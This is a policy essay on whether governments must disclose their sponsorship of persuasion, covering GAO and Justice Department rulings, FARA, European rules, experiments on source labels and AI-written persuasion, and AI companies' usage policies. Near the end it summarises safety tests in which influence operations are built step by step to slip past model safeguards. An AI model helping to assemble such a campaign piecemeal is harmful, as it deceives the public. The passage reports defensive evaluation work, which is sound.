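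That distinction is workable, but it favours governments with good contacts. A viewer watching a retired general repeat Pentagon talking points is about as badly informed as one watching Karen Ryan. Inside Defense noted that the 2009 review did not examine the analysts' business ties either. *A Fish Out of Water*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, criticises GAO's approach as inadequate for social media.

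### Is plain information propaganda?

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, disagreed with GAO almost at once. Its *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) concluded that the Medicare reports were lawful because they gave information and did not advocate. It listed other agencies that had distributed finished news reports for years. In March 2005 the office reminded every department, in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases*, that GAO is part of the legislative branch and that GAO's legal advice does not bind them.

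The two offices agreed on many points. The Office of Legal Counsel had advised in 1988 that an agency could not secretly use third parties to mould opinion. They disagreed about unsigned messages that advocate nothing. The Justice Department considers the secrecy harmless if the message only informs, while GAO thinks concealing the source is itself a violation, even if the content is unobjectionable.

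The unsigned cholera warning discussed earlier would pass the Justice Department's test, which counts in the test's favour. But the test requires someone to decide what counts as mere information. GAO thought the Medicare reports were not strictly factual, because they gave a favourable account of the new law with notable omissions. Selective reporting like this can persuade by itself, and a government's own officials are the wrong people to judge when it has. GAO's question is much easier for outsiders to answer, since anyone can watch the tape and see whether it names the agency.

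At first, the Justice Department's view prevailed. Farsetta reported that Mark McClellan, who ran Medicare, told a Senate committee he was bound by the department's reading and would not rule out more government-produced news releases. Congress then passed a 2005 spending law, quoted in Bolten (2005), *Statutory provision on Video News Releases*, that barred agencies from producing a prepackaged news story for American audiences without "a clear notification within the text or audio" that the agency had made or funded it. The Justice Department has since added a note to its 2004 opinion saying that the statute supersedes it.

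Congress did not extend that clause to paid commentators or borrowed social media accounts, so those cases still depend on GAO's opinions. In GAO's view, an agency that breaks a spending ban also violates the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending money that Congress has not provided, and must report the violation to the president and Congress. Agencies have used these reports to dispute GAO's findings. The Education Department contested the Williams finding, and GAO's *Department of Education* (2006) dismissed its reasons as ones GAO had already answered. The EPA wrote that no violation had occurred, so it had disciplined nobody and needed to do nothing more. According to Education Week (2005), the Education Department's inspector general had found no breach of federal law in the Williams contracts, though GAO noted that he had looked only at contracting rules.

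The sanction is therefore mostly embarrassment. It has had some effect, because the video cases led to a statute, and agencies that want to comply have a clear standard to follow. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, still summarises the rule strictly for officials, noting that there is no minimum sum and that even an agency's retweet can count. The ban applies only within the country, so it never covered the CIA's unsigned articles in foreign newspapers.

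### Labels on foreign messages

Foreign governments' efforts to persuade Americans fall under a different law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 after an inquiry into Nazi propaganda in the United States. It applies to people who do political or publicity work in the country under the direction of a foreign government or other foreign principal. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days, report their income and contracts, and file copies of what they distribute. The act exempts diplomats, ordinary commerce, lawyers in court and others.

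Agents required to register must also label their material with a conspicuous statement that they distribute it on behalf of the named foreign principal and that more information is on file with the Justice Department. Readers see this short notice with the message, and those who want more detail, such as reporters, can look up who paid and how much.

The best-known challenge to this arrangement came from Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show three films that the National Film Board of Canada distributed. Two were about acid rain, and the third, *If You Love This Planet*, was about nuclear war and won an Academy Award. The Justice Department had classed all three as "political propaganda", the statute's term at the time for material that needed a label. Keene argued that the government was smearing the films and that he would lose votes by showing them.

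In *Meese v. Keene* (1987) the Supreme Court ruled against Keene by five votes to three. Justice Stevens, who later wrote the opinion protecting Mrs McIntyre's leaflets, reasoned that the statutory definition was broad and neutral, covering accurate material as well as lies, and that the words "political propaganda" did not have to appear on the label. In his view, Congress had only required that audiences receive extra information, without banning or editing the films, and Keene could add whatever he liked in reply. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought this ignored how people use the word. He argued that most people take "propaganda" to mean something deceitful, so a government that attaches it to a film discourages people from showing it.

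Blackmun probably had the better argument about the language, and in 1995 Congress replaced the disputed term in the statute with "informational materials". A label should therefore identify only the sponsor.

Compliance has been poor for most of the law's history. A 2016 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that registrants often filed late and often left the required statement off their materials. The department brought seven criminal cases in the half-century to 2015. It became more active after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and in 2017 the company that produced the Russian state channel RT's American programmes registered under pressure. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee media company that published videos by well-known American commentators. According to the indictment, the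 commentators were told the money came from a private investor, who did not exist. If so, they were as unwitting as the writers for *Encounter* and could not have fulfilled a duty to label.

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" and the department's specialists to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Civil enforcement is weak because the department has no subpoena power in civil FARA inquiries and, under a 2024 federal appeals court ruling, cannot sue to make someone register after their work for the foreign principal has ended. In a September 2025 memorandum, the president directed investigators to look for FARA violations among organisations he described as supporting domestic terrorism. Prosecutors are therefore expected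 to pursue one set of targets harder while showing restraint elsewhere, which is the uneven enforcement that a disclosure rule is supposed to avoid.

### Newer rules in Europe

Three European regimes have come into operation since the summer of 2025. Two concern the sponsor and one concerns the machine.

| Rule | Concerns | What it requires | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on political advertising | The sponsor | A label on each political advertisement naming who paid and who controls them, with a fuller notice behind it | Applies in full since 10 October 2025 |
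| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The machine | Machine-readable marks on synthetic output, and a visible notice on deepfakes and some published text | Applies since 2 August 2026, with a grace period of a few months on marking for systems already on the market |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | The sponsor | Registration of political influence work that a foreign state directs | In operation since 1 July 2025 |

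Of these laws, the EU regulation comes closest to requiring states to identify themselves as the source of their persuasion. It covers paid messages meant to influence a vote or legislation. In the three months before an election or referendum, it bars advertising services from selling to sponsors from outside the EU. Its first large effect was unplanned. Google and Meta judged the rules unworkable and stopped carrying political advertising in the EU, so users of the biggest platforms seldom see the labels it requires. The regulation also covers only advertising in a fairly ordinary sense. A state that invents a local reporter or runs a thousand fake commenters buys no ad space, so there is no seller to ask for the sponsor's name.

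Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. An organisation that uses a generator must tell viewers when a video is a deepfake. It must also disclose AI-written text published to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake newspaper could comply without naming its sponsor, either by putting an AI notice under every article or by having an editor review the articles and take responsibility for them.

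The British scheme has two tiers. Under the political tier, anyone whom a foreign state directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days, and the government publishes the entry. The stricter tier, which ministers have applied to Russia and Iran, covers nearly all activity that the state directs. The scheme does not require a label on the message, but the political tier exempts a public communication if it is reasonably clear from the communication itself that a foreign power is behind it. A government's agent can therefore either sign the message or register the work. Signing informs the audience more directly, since few people check a register before they watch a video.

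### What an AI company can borrow

GAO's question about the target audience would work in an AI company's rules with little change. A reviewer would ask who is meant to see the piece, and whether those people will learn from it which state is speaking. Telling only the editor, the platform or the AI company would not count. The reviewer could also follow GAO in judging each part of a package separately. A ministry can send journalists background notes under a covering letter that names it, but a script for broadcast needs the ministry's name in the script itself.

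The 2005 statute requires the notice to appear within the text or audio of the story. An AI company could copy that wording into its contracts with governments and have the model include a line naming the sponsor in each draft by default. Someone could still delete the line, but that would be an identifiable, deliberate act. GAO distinguished between omitting a notice and removing one in the drug office case, noting that no broadcaster had removed a notice the agency had included.

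For intermediaries, the American cases suggest asking who supplied the words or paid for them. If a government wrote the message or bought the commentary, the audience should be told, even when the speaker sincerely agrees with it. If the government only briefed someone who then spoke freely, the speech is their own. AI makes breaches of this rule much harder for outsiders to detect. The EPA's supporters mostly worked from one draft, and the similarity of their posts made the campaign easy to spot. A model could give each of 980 people a different text in their own style, and each could truthfully say they had chosen and edited it. The government would still have supplied the words, so the same rule should apply.

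An AI company would have to apply these tests with much weaker investigative powers. GAO could ask for contracts, invoices and scripts, and even then the Education Department produced only one of Williams's columns. Prosecutors in a criminal case can subpoena bank records, which is how they can trace a payment from Moscow to Tennessee. An AI company has only the customer's prompts and account details, and whatever investigators can find in public.

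An AI company has no register of its own. It can check customers against the American and British registers, and a match would be useful, but the customers who matter most are unlikely to be listed. It could require government customers and their contractors to declare their sponsors, and close the accounts of those that don't. That is a much lighter penalty than prison, and a banned customer can go to another supplier or run an open model itself.

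Appeal is the hardest part of these laws for an AI company to reproduce. Keene took his complaint to the Supreme Court, and the EPA could respond to Congress in writing. A customer whose account an AI company closes for hiding a sponsor can usually complain only to that company, which may be reluctant to reveal its evidence for fear of teaching others to avoid detection. A wrong finding could cut off a small newspaper or an exile group that no state controls, so a company that borrows GAO's test should also follow GAO in publishing its reasons, at least in outline, and let someone outside the investigating team consider the customer's reply.

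## Does knowing the sponsor change what people believe?

GAO did not have to decide whether viewers would have thought differently about the Medicare drug benefit if they had known that officials approved Karen Ryan's script. An AI company choosing where to draw its line has more reason to consider that question. If people discount a message once they learn that a foreign ministry sent it, a rule against hidden sponsors protects their opinions as well as their right to know who is talking. If they believe it just as readily with the ministry's name on it, the rule protects only that right, and the signed campaigns it permits will still change minds.

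The answer also affects whether governments can justify hiding their role. The Jackson Committee wanted much more American material to go out unattributed because it thought foreigners would not believe it otherwise. If naming the government makes material only slightly less believable, that is a poor reason to conceal the source.

### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles on current issues, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication, which the researchers varied while keeping the text the same. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy,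 while others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, straight after, and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who turned up all three times, each of whom read four articles. The table gives the share of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position, minus the share after which the student had moved away. The four-week figures are the sum of the change straight after reading and the change over the following four weeks.

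| Name on the article | Straight after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| A source the students trusted | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| A source the students distrusted | 6.6% | 14.0% |

The source's name made a large difference on the day and none a month later. On submarines the immediate gap was even wider, at 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The students learned the facts in the articles about equally well whichever name they saw, but those who read an article attributed to *Pravda* did not at first accept its conclusion.

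Hovland and Weiss thought that people gradually stop connecting a message with its source. After four weeks, many students could still name a distrusted source when asked, but they no longer thought of it when they thought about submarines. Hovland had seen something similar in wartime research on American soldiers, whose opinions had shifted more nine weeks after an army propaganda film than five days after it. He and his co-workers called this the sleeper effect.

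The experiment tested 61 students from one history class, which is weak evidence for a general rule. It also had no group that read the articles without a named source, so it cannot show whether the gap came from trust in Oppenheimer or distrust of *Pravda*. The gap also varied a good deal by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

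### How long the discount lasts

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, and some advised giving up on it. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports to find out when the effect occurs. They measured change in standard deviations, which let them compare studies that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

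People who had read a message from a trusted source drifted back toward their earlier views by about 0.21 over time. People who had a reason to distrust the message became slightly more persuaded, by 0.08, but so did people who had read no message, so on average the distrusted message did not become more persuasive. The gap between the trusted and distrusted messages closed mainly because the trusted message's effect faded. Much of the advantage a state gets from publishing through a fake local newspaper is therefore temporary.

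In the stronger version of the effect, a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. This happened when readers learned the reason for distrust after the message and also cared about the subject, knew something about it or read the message more than once. Persuasion then grew by roughly 0.25. When the reason for distrust came first, persuasion barely grew. Kumkale and Albarracín's explanation is that a reader who has already weighed the arguments keeps them, while a warning added afterwards fades faster.

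Where the notice appears matters to anyone drafting a disclosure rule. The American statute on video news releases requires a notice within the text or audio, so a sponsor could comply by putting it at the end. The evidence favours putting it at the beginning. But most of that evidence comes from American university students, in groups that averaged only 27 people, and most of it dates from the 1960s to the 1980s.

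Kumkale and Albarracín also found that messages with no source attached persuaded people about as well as messages from trusted sources. They presume that readers gave the unnamed author the benefit of the doubt. If that is right, a government gains nearly as much by leaving its name off as by inventing a respectable author, which is one more reason not to treat a missing name online as harmless.

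Warnings about falsehood also wear off. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, labels on false political headlines worked at first, but two weeks later, people who saw the headlines again without the labels believed many of them. When people see an article again because a friend forwarded it or another site copied it, the label is usually missing, and laundering relies on this.

### State media with the name showing

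Few of the sources in the experiments so far were governments. Two studies of RT directly tested whether Americans resist a Russian message when they know it is Russian.

Fisher (2020), in *Demonizing the enemy*, had Americans read an RT article criticising the Ukrainian government. Some readers learned that it came from RT, some also learned about the network's aims, and some learned neither. Reading the article lowered their opinion of Ukraine, even when they knew about the source.

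Carter and Carter (2021) found in *Questioning More* that exposure to RT made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States giving up its role as a cooperative world leader. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government paid for RT. But RT did not change what Americans thought about conditions at home or about the Russian government. Carter and Carter argue that people are easier to persuade about foreign affairs because they have less experience of their own to compare with what they read.

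That is plausible, and it weakens the case for drawing the line at attribution, because most foreign propaganda is about foreign affairs. But both studies showed RT to people who mostly would never have sought it out, so they measure how a state outlet affects readers it has already reached. An openly Russian channel may reach far fewer readers than a fake local one. Attribution could therefore greatly reduce the audience even if it hardly changes the effect on those who do read.

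*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), by the political scientist Daniel Mattingly and colleagues, is the largest test of open state media, with an experiment in 19 countries on six continents. According to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based magazine, one group watched nature videos, another watched four videos from China's state broadcaster, CGTN, a third watched four from American government-funded broadcasters such as the Voice of America, and a fourth watched two Chinese and two American videos.

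The Diplomat (2024) reported that 16% of people who saw only nature videos preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 54% of those who saw the Chinese videos. That is a large shift for four short videos, and some of it probably would not last. The American videos moved people less, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests is partly because opinion in these countries already favoured the United States, leaving China more room to gain.

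The study compares one country's videos with another's, not signed videos with unsigned ones, so it cannot show the effect of naming the sponsor. It does show that a government can persuade people without hiding its role, because CGTN made these videos for release under its own name.

### Labels that people miss

Social media companies have labelled state media since 2018, when YouTube began putting a notice under videos from outlets such as RT. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested that notice in two online experiments, with 580 Americans in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Participants watched either a video about birdwatching or an RT clip. The RT clip came with no label, with YouTube's own label beneath it, or with the same words filling the screen for ten seconds before and after.

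In April, YouTube's label was pale grey, and people who saw it were no more likely to know that the Russian state funded RT than people who didn't. By July, YouTube had made the label blue, and the color change alone raised the share of viewers who knew from 36% to 51%. When the label's words appeared on the video itself, the share was 64%.

July's clip accused the mainstream American press of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a label, it lowered trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by about 5%. The drop was smaller with YouTube's label, and viewers who saw the on-screen label had trust levels indistinguishable from those of people who had watched a birdwatching video. The results appear to favour labels, but the original effect was small. Nassetta and Gross also compared each group with the birdwatching group, and a labelled group can be close to that baseline even if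 the difference between labelled and unlabelled viewers is not reliable.

A label can also reveal a hidden sponsor. In October 2020, days before the presidential election, Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, 2021) showed 1,483 Americans political posts modelled on real disinformation, under the names of apparently ordinary users. Democrats saw a post alleging voter suppression by Republicans, and Republicans saw one alleging fraud by Democrats. Some posts carried an alert saying the platform had found that the account belonged to "a foreign government" or to the Russian government. The table shows how much each alert reduced the probability that a reader called the post true.

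| Readers | "Foreign government" alert | "Russian government" alert |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on Twitter | 26.4% | 23.2% |
| Republicans on Twitter | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Democrats on Facebook | No significant effect | 18.6% |
| Republicans on Facebook | No significant effect | No significant effect |

These are the largest effects of disclosure in any of the modern studies, and they concern the case that matters most here, a state posing as a citizen. Two things probably inflate them. The alert had a conspicuous warning symbol and told readers that somebody had tried to fool them, which a ministry's signature on its own video does not do. The largest effects also come from the smallest samples. The study's *Experimental conditions and subjects appendix* puts 1,057 people in the Facebook groups, which leaves about 426 for six Twitter groups, one of which had only 54 members.

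Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested the tags Twitter used. In May 2022 they showed 2,555 Americans a series of tweets, six of them under the name of *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Small grey text under the name labeled it Chinese state-affiliated media, Serbian state-affiliated media, or simply state-affiliated media, depending on the group. Participants rated each claim's accuracy from one to four.

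The tags had no measurable effect on the scores for false claims, which were 1.92 without a tag and 1.96 with one. The estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny reduction. A fact-check label reading "false information" lowered the score to 1.73. The tags also did not lower trust in *Global Times* as a source.

Most participants had not seen the tags. Between 15% and 31%, depending on the tag, correctly recalled it afterwards, compared with 52% for the fact-check label, although 84% passed an attention check on the tweets. Betzer and colleagues found two mistakes in the materials for the Chinese tag, including a tweet that lacked it, but the Serbian and unnamed-country versions failed too.

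The newspaper's name hadn't helped either. Only 12.6% of participants said they had heard of *Global Times*, about the same as the 12.3% who said they had heard of an outlet the researchers had made up.

Naming the sponsor can also make a message more believable. A third of the participants said they had at least a moderate amount of trust in state-affiliated media, and among them the Chinese and Serbian tags made false claims slightly more believable, perhaps because they took "state" to mean official and therefore reliable. Betzer and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Tao and Horiuchi in which tags naming authoritarian countries had no effect, but posts from the state media of democracies looked more accurate once tagged.

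### What happened when Twitter dropped its labels

Experiments like these usually show people one post at a time and ask them about it. Evidence from live platforms is harder to interpret, but it covers what people do when no one is questioning them.

Twitter introduced its state media labels in August 2020. Sharing of Chinese state media on the platform fell afterwards, according to a study by Liang and colleagues that Betzer and colleagues summarise. Moravec and colleagues found that labels on Facebook reduced engagement with state media posts, but only when users noticed the labels, and more so when the country had a bad reputation.

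Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube applied their rules for labelling state media unevenly. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Inconsistencies in State-Controlled Media Labeling*, written by a coalition of research groups during the 2020 American campaign, found a significant gap between what the platforms had promised and what they did. A reader who knew about the labels could have mistaken an unlabelled state outlet for an independent one.

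In April 2023, Twitter put the "state-affiliated" label on National Public Radio, an American broadcaster that the government does not control, and NPR stopped posting on the site. Later that month, Twitter removed the labels from all accounts, including those of Russian and Chinese state outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then measured a 70% rise in engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation sources.

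When Twitter introduced the labels in 2020, it also stopped recommending the labelled accounts to users, and it lifted that restriction around the time it dropped the labels. The labels therefore may not have caused the fall in 2020 or the rise in 2023. If Betzer and colleagues are right that hardly anyone noticed the grey text, the recommendations probably explain most of both changes. A platform can limit a state outlet's reach without changing what any reader thinks of it. An AI company can't limit reach this way, since it doesn't control where its customers' material goes.

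### Words written by a machine

Most of this research used articles and videos made by people. Governments can now generate persuasive text with a model, and several recent experiments suggest that such text does persuade people. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss hundreds of political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversation persuaded people considerably more than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the training and prompting that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

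In the same month, a team that included the psychologist David Rand published experiments in *Nature* on conversations about presidential candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a hundred-point scale, and in Canada and Poland the shifts among opposition voters were around ten points. These shifts occurred even though the researchers had told participants that they were talking to an AI.

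Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label alone in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told a third of the readers that an expert AI model had written it, told another third, falsely, that a human policy expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest.

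The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference. It also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. This time participants had noticed the label, and about 95% of those told the message was by AI believed it. Within the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the total. Only older participants seemed to react worse to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written.

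Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions. Readers might take a label more seriously when the issue is a war or a disputed border, or they might refuse to be persuaded by anyone. "Expert AI model" is also a flattering label, and text labeled simply as computer-generated might be less persuasive.

Earlier studies were more mixed. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which readers rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but thought the advice was just as good and were as willing to use it. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a health authority. A third found that arguments labeled as AI-written persuaded people significantly less than the same arguments labeled as human-written,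 especially when the label named a human expert. This last result directly contradicts the finding of Gallegos and colleagues. The experiments differed in topic, wording and the public's familiarity with AI, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University studied hidden AI propaganda in the field. Their case was DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as a Washington news outlet and in 2023 began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other publishers' articles. They reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that the site then published far more, on a wider range of subjects, and that survey participants found the newer articles as persuasive as the older ones. Both sets of articles came from the same disguised site, so the study doesn't show how persuasive either would have been if labeled as Russian.

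None of these experiments varied both information about the sponsor and whether the material was attributed to AI. Gallegos and colleagues varied the supposed author but did not involve governments, while the RT studies varied what people knew about the government and used material from before generative AI was common. To settle the question for AI companies, a test would need to give four groups the same text with a ministry's name, an AI label, both or neither. Adding up results from separate studies would be less reliable, because a viewer who reads "made with AI" may feel sufficiently warned and never read the ministry's name.

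### Trust, belief and sharing

The studies disagree most clearly about belief. Learning that a distrusted source was behind a message made a large difference to Yale students in the short run and to American Twitter users in 2020, but none to the people who read RT stories in Fisher's study or in Carter and Carter's. Inattention explains why Twitter's own tags failed, but not the RT results, because those researchers told people plainly who was paying.

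What the notice reveals may matter more. Arnold and colleagues' alert revealed a deception, which gives readers a reason to doubt everything the source wrote. A notice that Russia funds RT reveals an interest, and people seem to discount what they read only modestly for that, particularly when the subject is a country they know little about. If so, exposing a hidden sponsor hurts a campaign much more than naming the sponsor at the outset would have. Governments that hide their sponsorship risk that damage for an advantage that may be small.

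The evidence on trust is mixed. Nassetta and Gross's on-screen label protected trust in the mainstream press, but YouTube's own label also made people warier of any outlet they didn't know, which would include honest small newspapers. Betzer and colleagues tested whether labelling a few posts instead makes the unlabelled ones look verified, as some critics fear, and did not find that effect.

Sharing seems easier to influence than belief, at least on Twitter, where the alerts Arnold and colleagues tested made supporters of both parties less willing to like or share the posts. The alerts had no such effect on Facebook. Participants only reported what they would do, and people may be more careful in a survey than on their phones. Still, someone who half believes a post may not want friends to see them repeating a foreign government's words. For a campaign that relies on ordinary users to spread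 its posts, that reluctance could matter more than any change in belief.

An AI company's policy should call for the sponsor's name to appear at the start of the message itself, in words an ordinary reader understands ("the Russian government made this video" is better than "state-affiliated media"). Even then, the company should expect attributed campaigns to persuade people, and a false atrocity story may do nearly as much damage with a minister's name on it as without one.

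The experiments on RT, on Twitter's tags and on alerts about hidden accounts all tested Americans, many of whom probably already disliked the Russian or Chinese government. The hidden campaigns that AI companies have found often targeted people in other countries. A radio listener in Bangui may think well of Russia, and learning that Russia sponsored a message might make that listener trust it more.

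## What current usage policies forbid

Anthropic forbids customers to hide who sponsors a message. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, have no such rule for ordinary customers. Their policies cover hidden state campaigns, if at all, through clauses on deceit, elections, fake accounts or false identities.

The clauses that bear on state persuasion fall into five types, and most companies combine several.

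| Type of rule | What a reviewer has to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Whether the audience will know who is speaking | Anthropic's ban on hidden sponsorship |
| Subject matter | What the message is about | OpenAI's ban on campaigning for candidates |
| Actor | Who the customer is or works for | OpenAI's approval rule for intelligence work |
| Scale | How many messages there are and who sends them | OpenAI's ban on automated campaign emails |
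| Place of access | Where the customer is | Anthropic's list of supported regions |

### How Anthropic came to its rule on sponsors

Until September 2025, Anthropic restricted political persuasion mainly by subject. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade customers to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position", to lobby officials, or to campaign to sway the public on particular laws or policies. The policy therefore forbade both a foreign ministry's signed video arguing for a position on a border dispute and a fake newspaper's video doing the same. It also forbade a leaflet like Mrs McIntyre's against the school tax, whether or not it carried her name.

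In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said users had found that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The revised policy, which took effect that September, permitted ordinary advocacy but forbade personalised targeting of voters and "artificial or deceptive political movements" that misrepresented their source, scale or nature.

That wording suited fake protest groups better than state propaganda, since a fake newspaper that reprints a foreign broadcaster is not obviously a political movement. Anthropic could still apply its separate ban on fake personas, but that ban covered only people acting "without consent or legal right", and an intelligence service working under its own country's laws could have claimed that right.

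The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers. This covers black propaganda, because a false byline misrepresents the sponsor. The ban on intentional concealment also covers much grey propaganda, including content from a front organisation that is open about everything except its funding. The clause isn't limited to elections or governments, so it would also apply to a drinks company's hidden campaign against a sugar tax.

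The clause goes further than the argument from deception in one respect, because a ministry that deliberately leaves its name off violates it even if nobody is deceived. The clause therefore forbids the unsigned cholera warning, and the policy has no emergency exception for ordinary customers.

Unlike GAO's test, the clause also doesn't specify where the sponsor's name has to appear. A ministry that listed its video contracts on its own website could argue that it had concealed nothing. A state broadcaster could argue this more convincingly, because it uses its real name.

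### Fake outlets and poisoned sources

Nearby clauses forbid customers from creating fake media outlets, or laundering content through "fake or ostensibly independent outlets" to hide that it all comes from one source. They also forbid building tools for such campaigns or selling them as a service, so a contractor like the Istanbul company behind "Malaysia Pulse" breaks the rules whoever its clients are.

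Anthropic also forbids customers to seed search engines and other AI systems with content that misrepresents its "origin, authorship, or independence". Many people now get information from chatbots that search the web and summarise what they find. Someone who sets up fifty websites that seem to confirm one another can get a claim into a chatbot's answer, and the person who asked may never look at the sites.

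A ministry that publishes thousands of pages under its own name, hoping that chatbots will absorb them, does not break this rule. But a chatbot may repeat the ministry's claims without naming the ministry, so an attributed campaign reaches users unattributed. Because the ministry has hidden nothing, it's hard to see how a rule for customers could prevent this. The chatbot's makers could prevent it by having the chatbot name the state outlets it relies on.

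### What a government may still do openly

Anthropic now permits most signed campaigns. Its policy states that the prohibitions don't rule out any industry or line of business as such. The policy would still forbid the defence ministry's signed atrocity story, because customers may not spread deceptive or misleading information about events or groups, or promote violence. Anthropic has both rules that the cholera and atrocity cases called for, one against hidden sponsors and one against falsehood and incitement.

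The policy does less to restrict persuasion in private. The current list has no direct replacement for the 2025 ban on personalised targeting of voters. A chatbot has to tell people at the start of a session that they are talking to an AI, but a ministry that did this and also gave its own name could still hold ten million private conversations about the border. Anthropic does forbid products that use manipulative techniques to distort behaviour "by impairing decision-making", but it doesn't define those techniques, and ordinary tailoring of an argument to its listener probably doesn't count.

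Anthropic also tests whether its models follow the rules. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports a test of 600 election requests, half harmful and half legitimate. Requests to write campaign content counted as legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

Anthropic then simulated longer conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step. It defines these operations by their use of fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. A single request for disinformation is easier to recognise than a campaign in which each request looks harmless, and real operators seldom reveal the whole plan.

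In the same round of tests, Anthropic checked whether models could run a campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, finished more than half of the tasks. Anthropic's guidance on software that carries out tasks by itself, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, accordingly bans automated influence operations by name.

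### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The ban applies whether or not campaigners give their names, and the policy has no clause about sponsors. The policy separately forbids "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

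OpenAI has been concerned about the volume of generated content for years. According to its changelog, it clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet or Instagram post generators. In 2023 Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the *New York Times* that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the interview.

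In early 2024, OpenAI barred applications for campaigning and lobbying "until we know more" about how well its tools persuade people, PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections* reported. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in November 2025 has the same political clause as the current text.

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate's staff may use ChatGPT to draft a speech, or to think up slogans that a person will deliver. They may not use it to make campaign emails or posts, run a chatbot that talks to voters, or decide which voter should get which message. OpenAI forbids messages tailored to particular groups even if a human reviews each one before it goes out.

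OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason is temporary, so the company may relax the rule one day, as Anthropic did in 2025. For now, OpenAI bans the private, individually tailored persuasion that Anthropic's policy permits, though the help page's definition covers it only on subjects people will vote on.

### A ministry's signed campaign abroad

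Suppose a foreign ministry wants a model to write scripts for five hundred short videos about its country's border dispute. Both companies do business in that country. The ministry will sign every video and keep to accurate facts. The videos are for the public in the neighbouring country, where no election is due. Anthropic's policy allows this.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's policy forbids the scripts. They aren't campaigning, because they don't concern a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, and they don't interfere with an election or deceive anyone. Lobbying is the nearest fit, but neither the policy nor the help page defines it. In the narrow sense, lobbying means pressing officials for a decision. Anthropic's 2024 text used a wider sense that included campaigns to win the public over on a specific policy, and the ministry's videos might well count as lobbying in that sense.

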